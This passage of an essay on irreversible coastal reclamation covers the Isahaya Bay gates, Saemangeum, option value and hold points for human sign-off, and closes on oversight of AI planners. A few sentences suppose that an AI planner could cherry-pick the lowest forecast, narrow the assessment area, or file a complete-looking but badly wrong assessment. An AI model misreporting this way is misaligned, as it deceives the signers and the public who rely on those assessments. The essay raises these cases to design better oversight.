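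The state had prepared to open them by studying the environmental effects, setting aside money, and hiring contractors to strengthen old dikes and provide another source of water. The contractors tried to start work on three days in the fall of 2013, but crowds of about 300, 450 and 560 people turned them back. The cities around the bay would not allow a groundwater survey, so the state planned a desalination plant instead. The prefecture then refused to hold the talks that river law required before construction.

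The state estimated that the preparations would cost at least ¥118.9 billion, nearly half of what the whole project had cost. This included ¥58.8 billion for flood protection, ¥20 billion to protect farming and ¥40.1 billion for the gates and the seabed around them. The fishers thought the plans were excessive and accused the state of giving opponents advance notice of the work, then using the protests as an excuse.

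The state went to court in 2014 to stop the fishers from enforcing the 2010 judgment. It lost in Saga and won on appeal in 2018, but the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019. In 2022 the Fukuoka High Court again ruled for the state. It called the 2010 judgment provisional, because the judges had relied on forecasts and limited the opening to five years. Since then, heavy downpours had become more frequent, and towns had planned their rivers and evacuations around a low reservoir. Farms had invested expecting fresh water to remain available. The Supreme Court let this ruling stand in March 2023.

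The delay had strengthened the case against opening the gates, because much of the harm the court wanted to prevent came from things people had built or planned while they were shut. *諫早湾干拓事業関連訴訟はなぜ長期化したか⑵* (Aoki, 2024), a law article on why the litigation lasted so long, traces the confusion to the decision not to appeal in 2010. A Supreme Court ruling either way would probably have given the state one consistent duty.

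### Whether opening would bring the fish back

Both sides can cite the catch figures to support their position. The first row of the table covers the main species, including shrimp, that three fishing cooperatives near the bay can catch under their shared rights, and the second row covers only fish.

| Catch in tonnes | 1997 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All main species | 2,700 | 1,100 | 2,420 | 3,240 |
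| Fish only | 1,945 | 467 | 748 | 690 |

By 2017 the total catch was higher than in 1997, when the dike closed, but the fish catch was only about a third as large. The state argued that the fisheries were recovering. The fishers replied that shrimp had accounted for the increase in 2013 and that other species were still declining. The state also pointed to large catches of jellyfish, which the fishers said they had caught because there was nothing else to catch. The High Court accepted that fish catches had not recovered, but it gave weight to the improvement in the total catch.

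The cause is also hard to establish. The total catch was above 5,000 tonnes around 1985, so much of the decline came before the dike closed. Studies that support the fishers describe a chain of effects. The closure slows the currents, so fresh water from the reservoir settles on top of the salt water and keeps oxygen from reaching the bottom. Algae from the reservoir sink and use up more oxygen as they rot, and the animals on the seabed die.

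An official scientific committee reported in 2017 that changes in the currents were limited to the bay and the nearby coast. It didn't confirm that the closure affected red tides (harmful algal blooms) or low-oxygen water. In a separate case in 2020, the Nagasaki court found that the closure had contributed to low oxygen in parts of the bay, but that the fishers hadn't shown that this harmed their own fisheries. The High Court rejected their appeal in 2023. According to Fukuoka Now's *Court rejects fishermen's floodgate appeal*, the judges accepted that the closure had reduced catches, but gave more weight to the project's public benefits and to the salt damage that opening the floodgates without preparations could cause.

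A long opening would have been the best test of whether the fisheries could recover. The 2010 judgment allowed five years partly to give scientists time to study the effects. The order was never carried out, so nobody knows how much of the decline the state could have reversed.

The evidence about the tidal flats is better. The state's environmental study, completed in 2012, predicted that opening the gates would let the water behind the dike rise and fall between 1.9 meters below sea level and 2.4 meters above it. It also predicted that some mudflat would form on the southern side, but less than there was before 1997. The gates span only 3.5 percent of the dike's length, so opening them is far from equivalent to removing the dike.

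Opening the gates would also destroy what had developed since they closed. About 600 hectares inside the dike had dried out and become home to reeds, trees and water birds, and nearly all of this would flood. Near the dike, fishers had taken up oyster farming and won a national prize in 2012, and the state warned that stirred-up mud would harm the oysters. The fishers who wanted the gates open answered that many oyster growers had switched only because their shellfish diving had failed after the closure. As with the row in the database, restoring the earlier state would erase what other people had since added.

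Farmers don't all agree either. Estimated output from the new fields rose from ¥2.36 billion in 2009 to ¥2.96 billion in 2018, but the fields have had poor drainage, frost and heat damage, and ducks eating the crops. In another appeal, farm companies on the reclaimed land asked for damages and for the gates to be opened, and lost.

The state says it paid about ¥28 billion in compensation for damage to fisheries and other losses, and it later offered a ¥10 billion fund to restore the Ariake Sea if the gates stayed shut. Many fishing organizations supported the fund, but the fishers who had won in 2010 refused it. Whether the loss counts as compensable depends on whose acceptance is needed.

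The 2023 decision did not end the dispute. In the agriculture ministry's *有明海の再生を願う皆様へ* (2023), the minister acknowledged that the state had failed to carry out the 2010 order and offered talks and support if those who wanted the gates open would pursue recovery through discussion instead of lawsuits. A fourth group of fishers continued a case it had filed in 2019. On October 14, 2026, the judges visited nine places around the bay, including farmland and fishing grounds, and heard from the fishers about what had changed, according to Saitama Shimbun's *諫早干拓地を裁判官が視察* (2026).

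### Letting the sea back into Lake Sihwa

Builders finished a 12.7-kilometer dike at Lake Sihwa in South Korea in 1994, and wastewater from nearby towns and factories collected behind it. Chemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the pollution in water can use up, reached about 17 milligrams per liter in 1997. The government began to let seawater back in through the gates and later gave up its plan for a freshwater lake. A 254-megawatt tidal power station opened in the dike in 2011 and greatly increased the flow of water in and out.

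The water became much cleaner, and animals returned to parts of the lakebed that had lacked oxygen. The seawater and better sewage treatment both helped. The mudflats that builders had turned into dry land did not come back. The tide inside the dike is still smaller than it was before the closure, and metals from the factories remain in the mud. Flushing the lake also moved some of its pollution out to sea.

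Sihwa was easier to reopen partly because the plan for it had failed. The lake was too dirty to irrigate crops, so few people had a reason to keep it as freshwater. The power station also gave its owner a reason to keep the seawater flowing. At Isahaya, farms were already using water from the reservoir. A closure that achieves its purpose can therefore be harder to reverse than one that fails, even if the gates are just as easy to open.

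### A reversal statement for each design

A regulator could require a planner to file a reversal statement with every design. The table gives a short version for the invented bay, with made-up figures in the same units as before. A's land is still worth 30. B has five cells of land worth 4 each, and the statement covers the removal of one cell.

| | A: closing dike | B: one separate cell |
|---|---|---|
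| What would return | The tide, to within 10 percent of its former range | Open mud at its former level |
| Who would do it | The port authority, if every landowner agrees | The port authority, if the cell's owners agree |
| Cost before anyone moves in | 4 for the work + 30 in lost land = 34 | 2 for the work + 4 in lost land = 6 |
| Cost ten years later | 34 + 20 for buildings and moving people = 54 | 6 + 3 for buildings and moving people = 9 |
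| Time | 2 years for the tide, 30 for the shellfish | 1 year for the mud, 10 for the shellfish |
| Chance that the shellfish return in that time | 20 percent | 70 percent |
| What would not return | Bird populations that had died out | The animals buried under the sand |

Removing all five cells before anyone moved in would cost 30, almost as much as reopening the bay under A. B's advantage is that the city can remove one cell that turns out to block the channel and keep the other four. Under A, the new land lies below sea level, so letting the tide back in would flood all of it.

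The statement also shows that a reversal can be possible but very unlikely. Reopening would take 34 units to undo the 3 units of extra harm expected from A, so it would make sense only if the harm turned out to be more than ten times as large.

It is better to give two reversal costs for each design than one, because reversal becomes more expensive as people settle. The statement should also list everything that others would have to do or accept. At Isahaya, this would have included another source of irrigation water, stronger dikes and pumps for the older land. The builders could have provided these before the first farmer arrived, when nobody yet had a reason to block the work. If they had found the cost too high, the government would have known before closing the dike that it probably couldn't rely on the gates.

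Someone other than the developer should check the statement, because a planner could exploit a lenient one. Suppose reversible losses count at half their normal weight. With the earlier penalty weight of 0.9, A's average loss of 4.0 would count as 2.0, and A would score 10 − 0.9 × 2.0 = 8.2. B would score 7.37 with the same allowance, so the planner would choose A, the dike, because engineers could in principle breach it. If the reviewer rejects A's claim because nobody is likely to spend 34 units on reopening the bay, A's score falls to 6.4, and B wins with 6.74 even without the allowance.

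## When waiting or building in stages is worth the cost

Reopening a closed bay can cost many times more than the harm it would undo, so a city has good reason to find out about the harm before closing the bay. It can postpone the project while scientists study the bay, or build part of the dike and watch what happens. Either choice takes time and money. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much such a delay is worth.

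### The value of deciding later

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain gain or loss with its average and approves a project if the total is positive. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that using averages leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. People may know more about the forests in ten years, but they can use that knowledge only if the forests are still there. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, called the amount the averages leave out "quasi-option value".

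In the invented bay, suppose the city can only build the closing dike or leave the bay alone, which is worth 0. Closing the bay is worth 10 units if the ecological harm turns out to be low, which has a probability of 0.6, and −12 if it turns out to be high. The expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

so a simple optimizer closes the bay now. But if a trial stage showed how bad the harm would be before the final closure, the city would go ahead only when the harm was low:

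0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0

The city should therefore pay up to 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8 units for the trial.

Few trials would be that good. If the trial detects high harm only half the time, the city still closes the bay by mistake in 20 percent of cases. The expected value is 6 − 0.2 × 12 = 3.6, and the trial is worth 2.4. If the harm shows only after the final closure, the trial is worth nothing. False alarms also reduce its value, because they lead the city to give up a good project. For a trial that detects high harm with probability d and gives a false alarm with probability f, the value is

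4.8d − 6f

or zero if this is negative, since the city can ignore the result. With d at 0.5 and f at 0.2, the trial is worth 1.2.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) turns the idea into a rule that a city should build now only if the project's net present value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to build later without having learned anything. For the bay, these two amounts are 4.8 and 1.2, which total 6.0. Closing now yields only 1.2, so the city should wait if waiting is free. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option to postpone is valuable because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime.

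An irreversible project can still be the right choice. If closing the bay were worth 1 unit even with high harm, the city would close it regardless of the trial's result, so the trial would have no value.

### Adding the value to a planner's score

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the value as a shadow tax on irreversible development. The tax leads a planner who ignores future learning to the right decision. With a tax of 4.8, closing the bay now scores 1.2 − 4.8 = −3.6, so the planner waits. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a similar legal principle of paying a premium to keep options open while new information comes in.

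This charge resembles an impact penalty, but designers can't set it once for every project because it depends on what someone will learn and when. Fisher and Hanemann also accept a critic's point that the charge should be a result of a proper analysis of the decision, not an input to it. A planner that considers what it may learn between stages has already accounted for the charge, so adding it again would make the planner wait too long.

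*Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (2025) describes a planner that learned by trial and error how to build seawalls for a simulated Manhattan. The simulated city made a decision every ten years until 2100, according to Rutgers University's *The most cost effective approaches to protect against rising seas are flexible*. The 2025 paper reports that using new sea-level observations at each step cut the expected net cost by 6 to 36 percent under moderate emissions and by 9 to 77 percent under high emissions, compared with conventional methods. But sea level can be measured without building a wall, while the harm from closing a bay may not appear until the bay is closed. In that case, waiting would not give the planner the information it needs in time.

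It is unclear how often quasi-option value would change a real decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

### What the early stages can reveal

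Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between independent learning, in which evidence comes from research or the passage of time, and dependent learning, in which it comes only from building, as with an exploratory oil well. They think independent learning is often more relevant to environmental harm. When only building provides the evidence, the case for building something is stronger, and the main question is how much to build. Similarly, Charlier argues in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual reason to hold back from releasing genetically modified organisms can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

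A city can learn a lot about its bay without building anything, by counting birds, modeling tides and studying bays that others have closed. Building part of a dike as a test is useful only for learning what these methods can't show. The table lists what a city might learn from a partial dike.

| Effect | What a partial closure can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sediment plumes | How much sediment escapes and where it drifts | Plumes from later work in faster currents |
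| Currents and tides | Whether the tidal model is accurate | Changes in the seabed over decades |
| Shellfish | Early losses near the finished sections | A collapse once too little tide gets in |
| Migratory birds | Whether they start to avoid the site | Whether displaced birds survive elsewhere |

Waiting or building in stages is most likely to be worthwhile when the side effects are plumes or changes in currents, because these respond to construction within hours or days and follow known physical laws. When Dutch builders closed the small channel at Wieringen, for example, Lorentz's committee could check its calculations before the main dike was finished.

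Harms that appear only past a threshold are much harder to detect with a trial. In the earlier example of a dike with ten sections, the harm appeared only when builders finished the eighth. Builders would have found no sign of it in a trial of seven sections, however severe it turned out to be.

Such a trial can be worse than no trial. Suppose the chance of high harm is 50 percent, so closing the bay has an expected value of −1 and the planner leaves it open. The planner wrongly believes that a seven-section trial would detect high harm half the time. When the trial finds nothing, the planner lowers the chance of high harm to one in three. It now expects a gain of about 2.7 and closes the bay, although the true expected value is still −1.

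A partial closure may also do different harm from a full one. EcoShape's *Interaction between tidal basins and ebb-tidal deltas* explains that nutrients can cause algal blooms when a closed basin becomes a stagnant lake. Where a barrier only weakens the tide, the tidal flats can erode badly. A city that partly closed its bay to test for algae might therefore find little algae and lose its mudflats instead. The phasing of the work can itself substantially affect how the seabed develops.

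The evidence is mixed on whether a partly built project gives early warning of harm to birds. Life in the mud beside the unfinished seawall at Saemangeum was already changing, which was some warning, but most of the decline in great knot numbers came in the second year after the wall was closed.

Building in stages helps only when the early stages show what effects the last one will have. Separate cells suit this better than a closing dike because the second cell has roughly the same effect as the first, at least until the combined loss reaches a threshold. A dike with large gates would allow a more realistic test, since operators could shut the gates for a season and then reopen them. That test would still miss slow effects, and the dispute at Isahaya Bay shows that people may object to reopening gates once they depend on the closure.

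### Stopping halfway across the Eastern Scheldt

The Dutch once abandoned a plan to dam an estuary when they were more than halfway across. In 1953 a storm surge broke dikes in 500 places in the southwest of the country and killed 1,835 people, according to ENR's *Hydraulic Engineering Marvel Still Protects the Dutch Delta*. The government responded with a plan to dam the estuaries there. Builders closed the 830-meter Zandkreek in 1960 and the Veerse Gat in 1961, according to Neeltje Jans' *The Delta Plan*. The salt water behind the second dam turned brackish. The Eastern Scheldt, whose mouth is 9 kilometers wide, came last.

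Builders had closed 5 of the 9 kilometers across the mouth of the Oosterschelde by building three islands when protests stopped the work, according to the flood museum Watersnoodmuseum. Opponents feared that a dam would turn much of the salt water fresh, kill many species and end the mussel and oyster catch. Zeeuwse Ankers' *Oosterschelde barrier* reports a protest group's estimate that the dam would cost 2 billion guilders, including damage, while raising the 200 kilometers of dikes behind it would cost 600 million. In 1974 a small majority in parliament voted against a permanent dam. Two years later the government chose a barrier with gates that would close only when the water was extremely high.

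Changing the plan was expensive. According to Rijkswaterstaat, the national water authority, the government had to terminate contracts, and builders added two more dams, partly to limit the barrier's effect on the tides inside. Rijkswaterstaat's *Eastern Scheldt Barrier* gives the construction dates as 1976 to 1986, so the barrier was finished 33 years after the flood. The gates kept the water salty and tidal, but the tide is weaker and has eroded the tidal flats.

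The pause was valuable because 4 kilometers were still open and the estuary was still tidal. But the protesters mainly objected to what the final closure would do, and they could have raised that objection without a half-built dam. Earlier closures nearby had already shown that sealing an estuary changes its water. The government therefore seems to have learned more from evidence independent of the project than from building part of the dam, and it could probably have used much of that evidence before it started building.

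### What delay and half-finished work cost

People remain exposed to floods while a city studies its bay. *A Flood Damage Allowance Framework for Coastal Protection* estimates that Manhattan's average annual loss from flooding could rise from $0.1 billion to about $1.6 billion by 2070. In a crowded city, families also have to wait longer for homes. Some opportunities don't come back, and a reclamation project that waits five years may lose its funding or the consent of its neighbors. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking to what extent a similar action taken later could still bring similar benefits.

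Building in stages also raises the price, because contractors have to bring their dredgers back or pay for them to stand idle. Suppose this adds 0.8 units to the cost of the dike, and each year of waiting costs an average of 0.5 units in flood damage and delayed housing. A longer trial detects more harm, but each extra year adds to the cost of waiting.

| Length of trial | Chance of detecting high harm | Value of the information | Cost | Net gain |
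|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 years | 70% | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 years | 90% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 95% | 4.6 | 5.8 | −1.2 |

A three-year trial is the best of these choices. A ten-year trial would give the most information but leave the city worse off than closing the bay at once. If shellfish took ten years to show any effect, no trial in this example would be worth running.

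The table leaves out the money that goes into the trial dike itself. Assume again that the new land is worth 30 and construction costs 20, or 2 for each of ten sections. If the city discovers high harm after building k sections and stops, it has lost 2k units. Even a perfect trial is then worth only

4.8 − 0.8k

or 4.0 after one section and 0.8 after five. After six it is worth nothing.

High harm is 22 units in this example, so after seven sections, finishing the dike yields 30 − 6 − 22 = 2, while stopping yields 0. As in the earlier ten-section example, the planner completes a dike that it should never have started, even though the exact harm is now known. People often make this worse by refusing to write off money they have already spent. *Fait accompli et normes techniques dans la conduite des projets publics* (Henry, 1991) addresses the fait accompli in public projects. Stopping a real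 dike partway may be worthwhile more often than this example suggests, because the final gap is the hardest part to build and much of the cost may remain.

If a planner's objective omits ecological harm, a trial counts only as a cost. When the rules require one, the planner will choose the cheapest trial they allow, which will probably be short, with few measurements. Someone other than the planner should therefore decide what to measure, for how long, and which results would stop the work, before much of the dike is built.

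### When the prospect of learning favors acting now

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed that the prospect of better information favors waiting when a choice is irreversible and all or nothing. He also found that a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into highways should pave less now the more it expects to learn later.

But the result did not hold for every irreversible choice. In another of Epstein's models, a saver decides how much to spend today before learning more about investment returns. The saver has a reason to keep more money until the information arrives. But better-informed investments will also make the remaining money go further, which is a reason to spend more today. The second reason outweighs the first if the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone avoids risk, is above 1. *The Irreversibility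 Effect Revisited* argues that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognized but can still fail, for example when people are very reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another.

*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions for predicting the effect of learning. When Ulph and Ulph added learning to a model with real data, they found that for most parameter values countries should cut emissions less now if they expect better information about the damage. The OECD chapter explains that people can't undo warming or recover the money they spend on preventing it, and that delay allows more warming.

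A low-lying city faces a similar conflict if the dike that closes the bay would also protect it from the sea. Suppose that during a five-year trial, an old sea wall has a one in four chance of failing and causing 20 units of damage. The expected loss is 5, slightly more than the 4.8 that even a perfect trial is worth, so the city should close the bay now. If workers could make the old wall safe for 1 unit, the trial would be worth up to 3.8 after that expense, and the city could study the bay without leaving people exposed to flooding.

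## Human sign-off: what is signed, when, and by whom

A trial stage protects a bay only if someone can stop the project when the results are bad. On most large projects, that person is whoever signs the next approval. The protection that signature gives depends on when the work has to wait for it, what the signer knows, who the signer is, and whether the signer can refuse. Getting one of these wrong can make the others useless. For example, a careful and independent regulator can do little for the bay's shellfish if the request arrives a week after construction has cut off the tide.

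### Where the work has to wait

A hold point is a stage at which work must stop until a named person releases it in writing. Builders often put one just before a step that will hide earlier work. For example, an inspector checks the steel bars in a foundation before workers pour concrete over them. Many contracts also have witness points, where the contractor must invite the inspector but may carry on if nobody comes. An AI planner working through the night could pass dozens of witness points before anyone read its invitations.

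The decisive hold point for a closing dike comes before the builders close the last gap. Until then the tide still reaches the mudflats, so refusing sign-off can save most of what the closure would destroy. After the gap is closed, a refusal can only begin a reversal, with the difficulties seen at Isahaya Bay.

A hold point just before the last gap is closed may come too late. In the invented dike with ten sections, the harm began when builders finished the eighth, so a hold point before the tenth would not have prevented it. The current also makes it unsafe to leave a narrow gap for long, so the signer would be under pressure to decide quickly. The hold point should therefore come while the opening is still wide enough to leave for months, and engineers should state that width in advance.

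Money already spent also weakens a late hold point. In the earlier example with 22 units of harm, a signer who weighs only future gains and losses would refuse to continue after five sections but approve the rest after seven, even with the same evidence. A dike therefore needs at least two hold points, one before the first rock goes in and one before the tide weakens much. The study of the bay should be finished before the first hold point.

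### Saemangeum's last gap

In 2001, the government told the builders at Saemangeum to finish the whole wall, so work continued until opponents persuaded a judge to stop it.

In spring 2003, four religious leaders led a march of about 300 kilometers to Seoul, bowing after every three steps, and 157 members of parliament declared their opposition to the project. The state corporation then sped up construction and closed the northern opening in June, as Koh and colleagues recount. Days later, environmental groups asked for an emergency suspension. The Seoul Administrative Court granted it on July 15, when 2.7 kilometers of the wall were still open. In January 2004, the High Court allowed work to resume.

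In a separate case, 3,640 residents went to court over whether the project was lawful at all. Two courts looked at the same facts and disagreed on every main issue.

| Issue | Administrative Court, February 2005 | High Court, December 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Farmland would be a poor investment | The project was feasible |
| Ecosystem | The government had not valued it accurately | Experts disagreed about its value |
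| Land use | The plan was ambiguous | The plan was adaptable |
| Water quality | The reservoir could not meet its targets | The reservoir could meet them |

The residents appealed to the Supreme Court. While the case was pending, the agriculture ministry said it intended to complete the wall in April (The Japan Times, *S Korean wetland faces doom*, 2006). The Supreme Court ruled for the government on March 16 (Lim, *South Korean Court Rejects Bid To Save Wetlands*, 2006), and builders closed the wall 36 days later, on April 21.

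Crews closed the last openings in the Saemangeum dike by raising a sill along their full length, then dumping rock and gabions (containers filled with stones) from trucks, according to Ha, Eo and colleagues (2010), in *Final closure of the Saemangeum tidal dike, South Korea*. The tide weakens gradually as the sill rises, so a hold point would have to specify a sill height as well as a width. Good weather let the crews finish three days early. Reuters' *Massive S Korea sea wall finished after long battle* (2006) reported that day that the government had still not decided how to use the new land.

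According to a published summary of the judgment, the Supreme Court of Korea (2006) accepted that the approvals had defects, including in the environmental assessment, but did not consider them substantial and obvious enough to make the project void. Approving a project with no assessment would be unlawful, but an inadequate assessment is normally just one factor in judging whether officials abused their discretion.

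The judges were therefore deciding whether old permissions were legally void, a much narrower question than whether to close the gap in 2006. Nobody had to sign a new statement that closing it was still a good idea, given what people knew by then about the birds and the mud. An AI planner could meet the same legal standard with an assessment that included every required part but was badly wrong.

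### What the ministry knew about the airport

A later dispute at Saemangeum was about the information used to approve an airport plan. The transport ministry wants to build an international airport on 340 hectares at the Sura tidal flat, which many birds still use. It finalized the basic plan in June 2022, and 1,297 people sued that September. On September 11, 2025, the Seoul Administrative Court ordered the plan canceled.

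The ministry had found that the risk of aircraft hitting birds was higher than at any other Korean airport, operating or planned. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Court Halts Saemangeum Airport Construction*, the court found that the ministry then intentionally played down the risk by applying its models inconsistently and narrowing the area it assessed. It had also failed to compare the risk between sites when it chose this one.

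*Court rules to halt Saemangeum airport project over environmental threats* (Lee, 2025) reported a projection of up to 45 collisions a year within 13 kilometers of the airport, compared with three at Incheon, the country's main airport, and 0.07 at Muan. Muan still had a fatal passenger jet accident in December 2024. The court reasoned that if such a disaster could happen there, the much higher risk at Saemangeum was an unprecedented hazard.

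Narrowing the area can greatly reduce such a forecast. If the 45 collisions were spread evenly over the circle with a 13-kilometer radius, a circle with a 5-kilometer radius would contain fewer than seven of them. These radii are only illustrative, but an assessor could produce a reassuring figure this way without altering any bird counts.

The ministry appealed. It argued that the airport would support balanced national development and bring investment to the region, and it promised more specific measures against environmental damage, according to Bizhankook's *Saemangeum International Airport Faces Cancellation Crisis*. 서울신문's *오는 10월 14일, 새만금국제공항 건설 운명의 날* (2026) reported that the ministry and the province still called the bird-strike risk manageable in August 2026.

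The Seoul High Court rejected the appeal on November 18, 2026. *‘조류 충돌 위험’ 새만금 국제공항 2심도 제동걸렸다* (안, 2026) reports that the judges said the ministry had put development first without examining safety and the environment as closely as their importance required. The ministry had relied mainly on experience at neighboring Gunsan airport to conclude that bird collisions were unlikely, although a siting model showed a considerably higher risk than at other airports. The ministry has since appealed to the Supreme Court, contesting how the High Court applied the law, as 정 (2026) reported on December 3 in *새만금공항 건설 대법원 판단 받는다…국토부, 2심 취소 판결에 상고*.

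Gunsan's record is relevant evidence because it covers real flights near the same birds. But the airport's only regular passenger route is to the island of Jeju, and an airport with few flights will have few collisions even if each flight is risky. At one collision per 10,000 flights, an airport with 2,000 flights a year would average one collision every five years, and an airport with 20,000 would average two a year. A signer who saw only the number of past collisions could easily conclude that each flight was safe when there had just been few flights.

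The two Saemangeum cases also differ in timing. The airport's opponents sued to cancel the plan within months, while the residents challenging the seawall sued in 2001 over a 1991 license. Korean law sets short deadlines for cancellation suits, and after they expire a challenger generally has to show that an approval is void, which is much harder. Publishing the evidence early therefore affects whether anyone can still challenge a signature.

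An AI planner that prepared its own approval documents could likewise choose a convenient model or boundary. If it ran a dozen versions of the forecast, it could submit the lowest. The signer should get every version the planner ran, with the same model and area used for each candidate site, and an explanation of any change the planner made after seeing a result.

### When AI drafts the assessment

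Officials may soon sign assessments that AI has largely written. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with OpenAI on DraftNEPABench, a test of how well AI coding agents can draft sections of environmental impact statements. An agent has to find facts in several documents, follow detailed instructions and cite its sources so that an expert can check them.

The test contains 102 tasks based on published statements from 19 government agencies. Nineteen specialists with drafting experience wrote the tasks, drawing on fields such as biology, geology, engineering and law. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes the results as promising and says the systems still need human oversight. It predicts that the tools will speed up the work but gives no figure for the time saved.

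Drafting well and forecasting well are different skills. The test's tasks come from statements that agencies have already published, and it doesn't compare the forecasts in them with what happened after construction. An agent could summarize a study of displaced shorebirds perfectly, with correct citations, and still fail to predict that the birds would starve. The test also doesn't measure whether officials read a fluent AI draft as critically as one from a colleague whose weaknesses they know.

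The same laboratory has made more than 140,000 environmental review documents searchable, covering over 50 years. Researchers could use them for a harder test, in which they pick projects finished ten years ago, give an agent only the evidence available before approval, and score its forecasts against later monitoring. They would have to use projects whose outcomes were not in the model's training data. Gaps in the monitoring data would limit such a test, as they have limited past audits.

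Faster drafting could still improve decisions if specialists spent the saved time checking. It could equally lead agencies to expect more statements from the same number of people. Recording how many hours a qualified person spent on the forecasts, and what that person changed, would help show which was happening.

### Who can stop the work in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's system for marine construction divides responsibility for stopping work among several parties. An environmental team takes the measurements. An independent environmental checker verifies them and reviews the team's conclusions. The developer's engineer instructs the contractor, and the government's Environmental Protection Department receives the reports and can enforce the permit.

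The system uses an action level as an early warning and a limit level to mark a more serious problem. For suspended sediment, projects commonly set the action level near the 95th percentile of pre-construction readings and the limit level near the 99th, along with a comparison to an upstream station. When a reading exceeds the action level, the team repeats the measurement, looks for the source, informs the others and discusses remedies with the contractor. If readings exceed the limit level on two or more consecutive sampling days, then under the standard plan the engineer considers ordering the contractor to slow or stop all or part of the marine work until readings fall back.

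This usefully gives everyone a task before an argument starts. The weak point is the word "consider". The independent checker advises, but the engineer, who works for the developer, gives the order. The developer also pays the checker, although permits require the checker to have no corporate ties to the developer or the contractor. The work also continues if the team concludes that a storm or another project caused the high reading.

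Some work near dolphins follows a simpler rule: observers must see no dolphins within a 250-meter radius for 30 minutes before the work starts. If a dolphin enters that zone, the work stops. This is a good hold point because the observer doesn't need a manager's permission or proof that the dolphin would suffer.

None of these rules could prevent the main loss at the third runway, the permanent loss of dolphin habitat, which the government had accepted when it approved the project. The rules govern disturbance during construction, so they provide a right to stop dredging for half an hour but not a right to refuse the design.

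When an AI plans the project, the person who signs at the decisive hold points should gain nothing from the land and should not depend on the developer for their job. A regulator who has to answer for the bill when a month's delay leaves a fleet of dredgers idle will find it hard to refuse on uncertain evidence, so refusing must not leave the regulator responsible for that bill. A contract can deal with this by setting the price of a delay in advance and making the developer pay it.

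### What European law would require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, notice when they are relying on them too much, disregard or override their output, and stop them safely. A related article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

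The Act would probably not cover the planner in the invented bay. Its list of high-risk uses does not include choosing the design of a land reclamation project. The list does include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and the Act also covers AI safety components in some regulated products. A system that controlled part of a city's water supply might qualify, while the system that recommended closing the bay probably would not, even though its recommendation could do far more damage.

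The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. A city that wants human oversight of a construction planner would do better to require it in the permit and the contract than to rely on Article 14.

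### When there are too many approvals

Requiring a signature for every risky step can produce more requests than anyone can examine. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of software agents to count the requests that their reversibility classes would produce. Their gate required approval for any action that could not be undone exactly, and for any action that might send out data the agent had read. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904 requests.

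That is 1.57 requests per run, or 22 percent of the agents' 8,761 actions. A cruder rule that only separated reading from writing would have produced 1,895 requests, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of requests, but they did improve detection. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have stopped that action in all 29 runs, and the cruder rule in 18. The gate would have caught the other 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a possible leak. No real people reviewed requests in the replay, so it measures how many requests there would be but not how well people would judge them.

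If a construction planner took 500 actions a day and needed approval for the same share, a reviewer would get about 110 requests a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take three hours and 40 minutes every day for years.

Research on doctors suggests that reviewers would become less careful as sign-off requests increase. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians' acceptance of on-screen reminders fell by about 30 percent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Clinicians ignore reminders because that is the quickest way back to their work. For the same reason, a tired reviewer of construction plans would more likely click "approve".

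Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images similar to baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Approving a dike is not much like searching an image, so these rates won't carry over exactly. If they did, and one request in 100 would cause 22 units of harm, the expected harm from missing it would be 0.30 × 22 = 6.6 units. If the planner sent only that request and one harmless one, the expected harm would be 0.07 × 22, or about 1.5 units, so adding 98 harmless requests would roughly quadruple it.

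Most routine decisions can share a signature. A regulator could approve a month of dredging within a set spill allowance and review it again only if the crews exceed that allowance. Each step that would remove a lasting option, such as narrowing the gap past the agreed width, should always need its own signature.

### Choosing the few questions worth asking

A planner can also work out which questions matter before it asks any. Lindner and colleagues cite a method from Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) in which a system asks a person which features of its surroundings it may change. The system treats every uncertain feature as off limits until it has an answer, and it looks for the questions whose answers would most affect its choice of plan.

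The 2018 method picks the set of questions with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the gap between the best plan the person would have allowed and the best plan known to be allowed once the person has answered. Maximum regret is the largest such gap across every possible combination of permissions.

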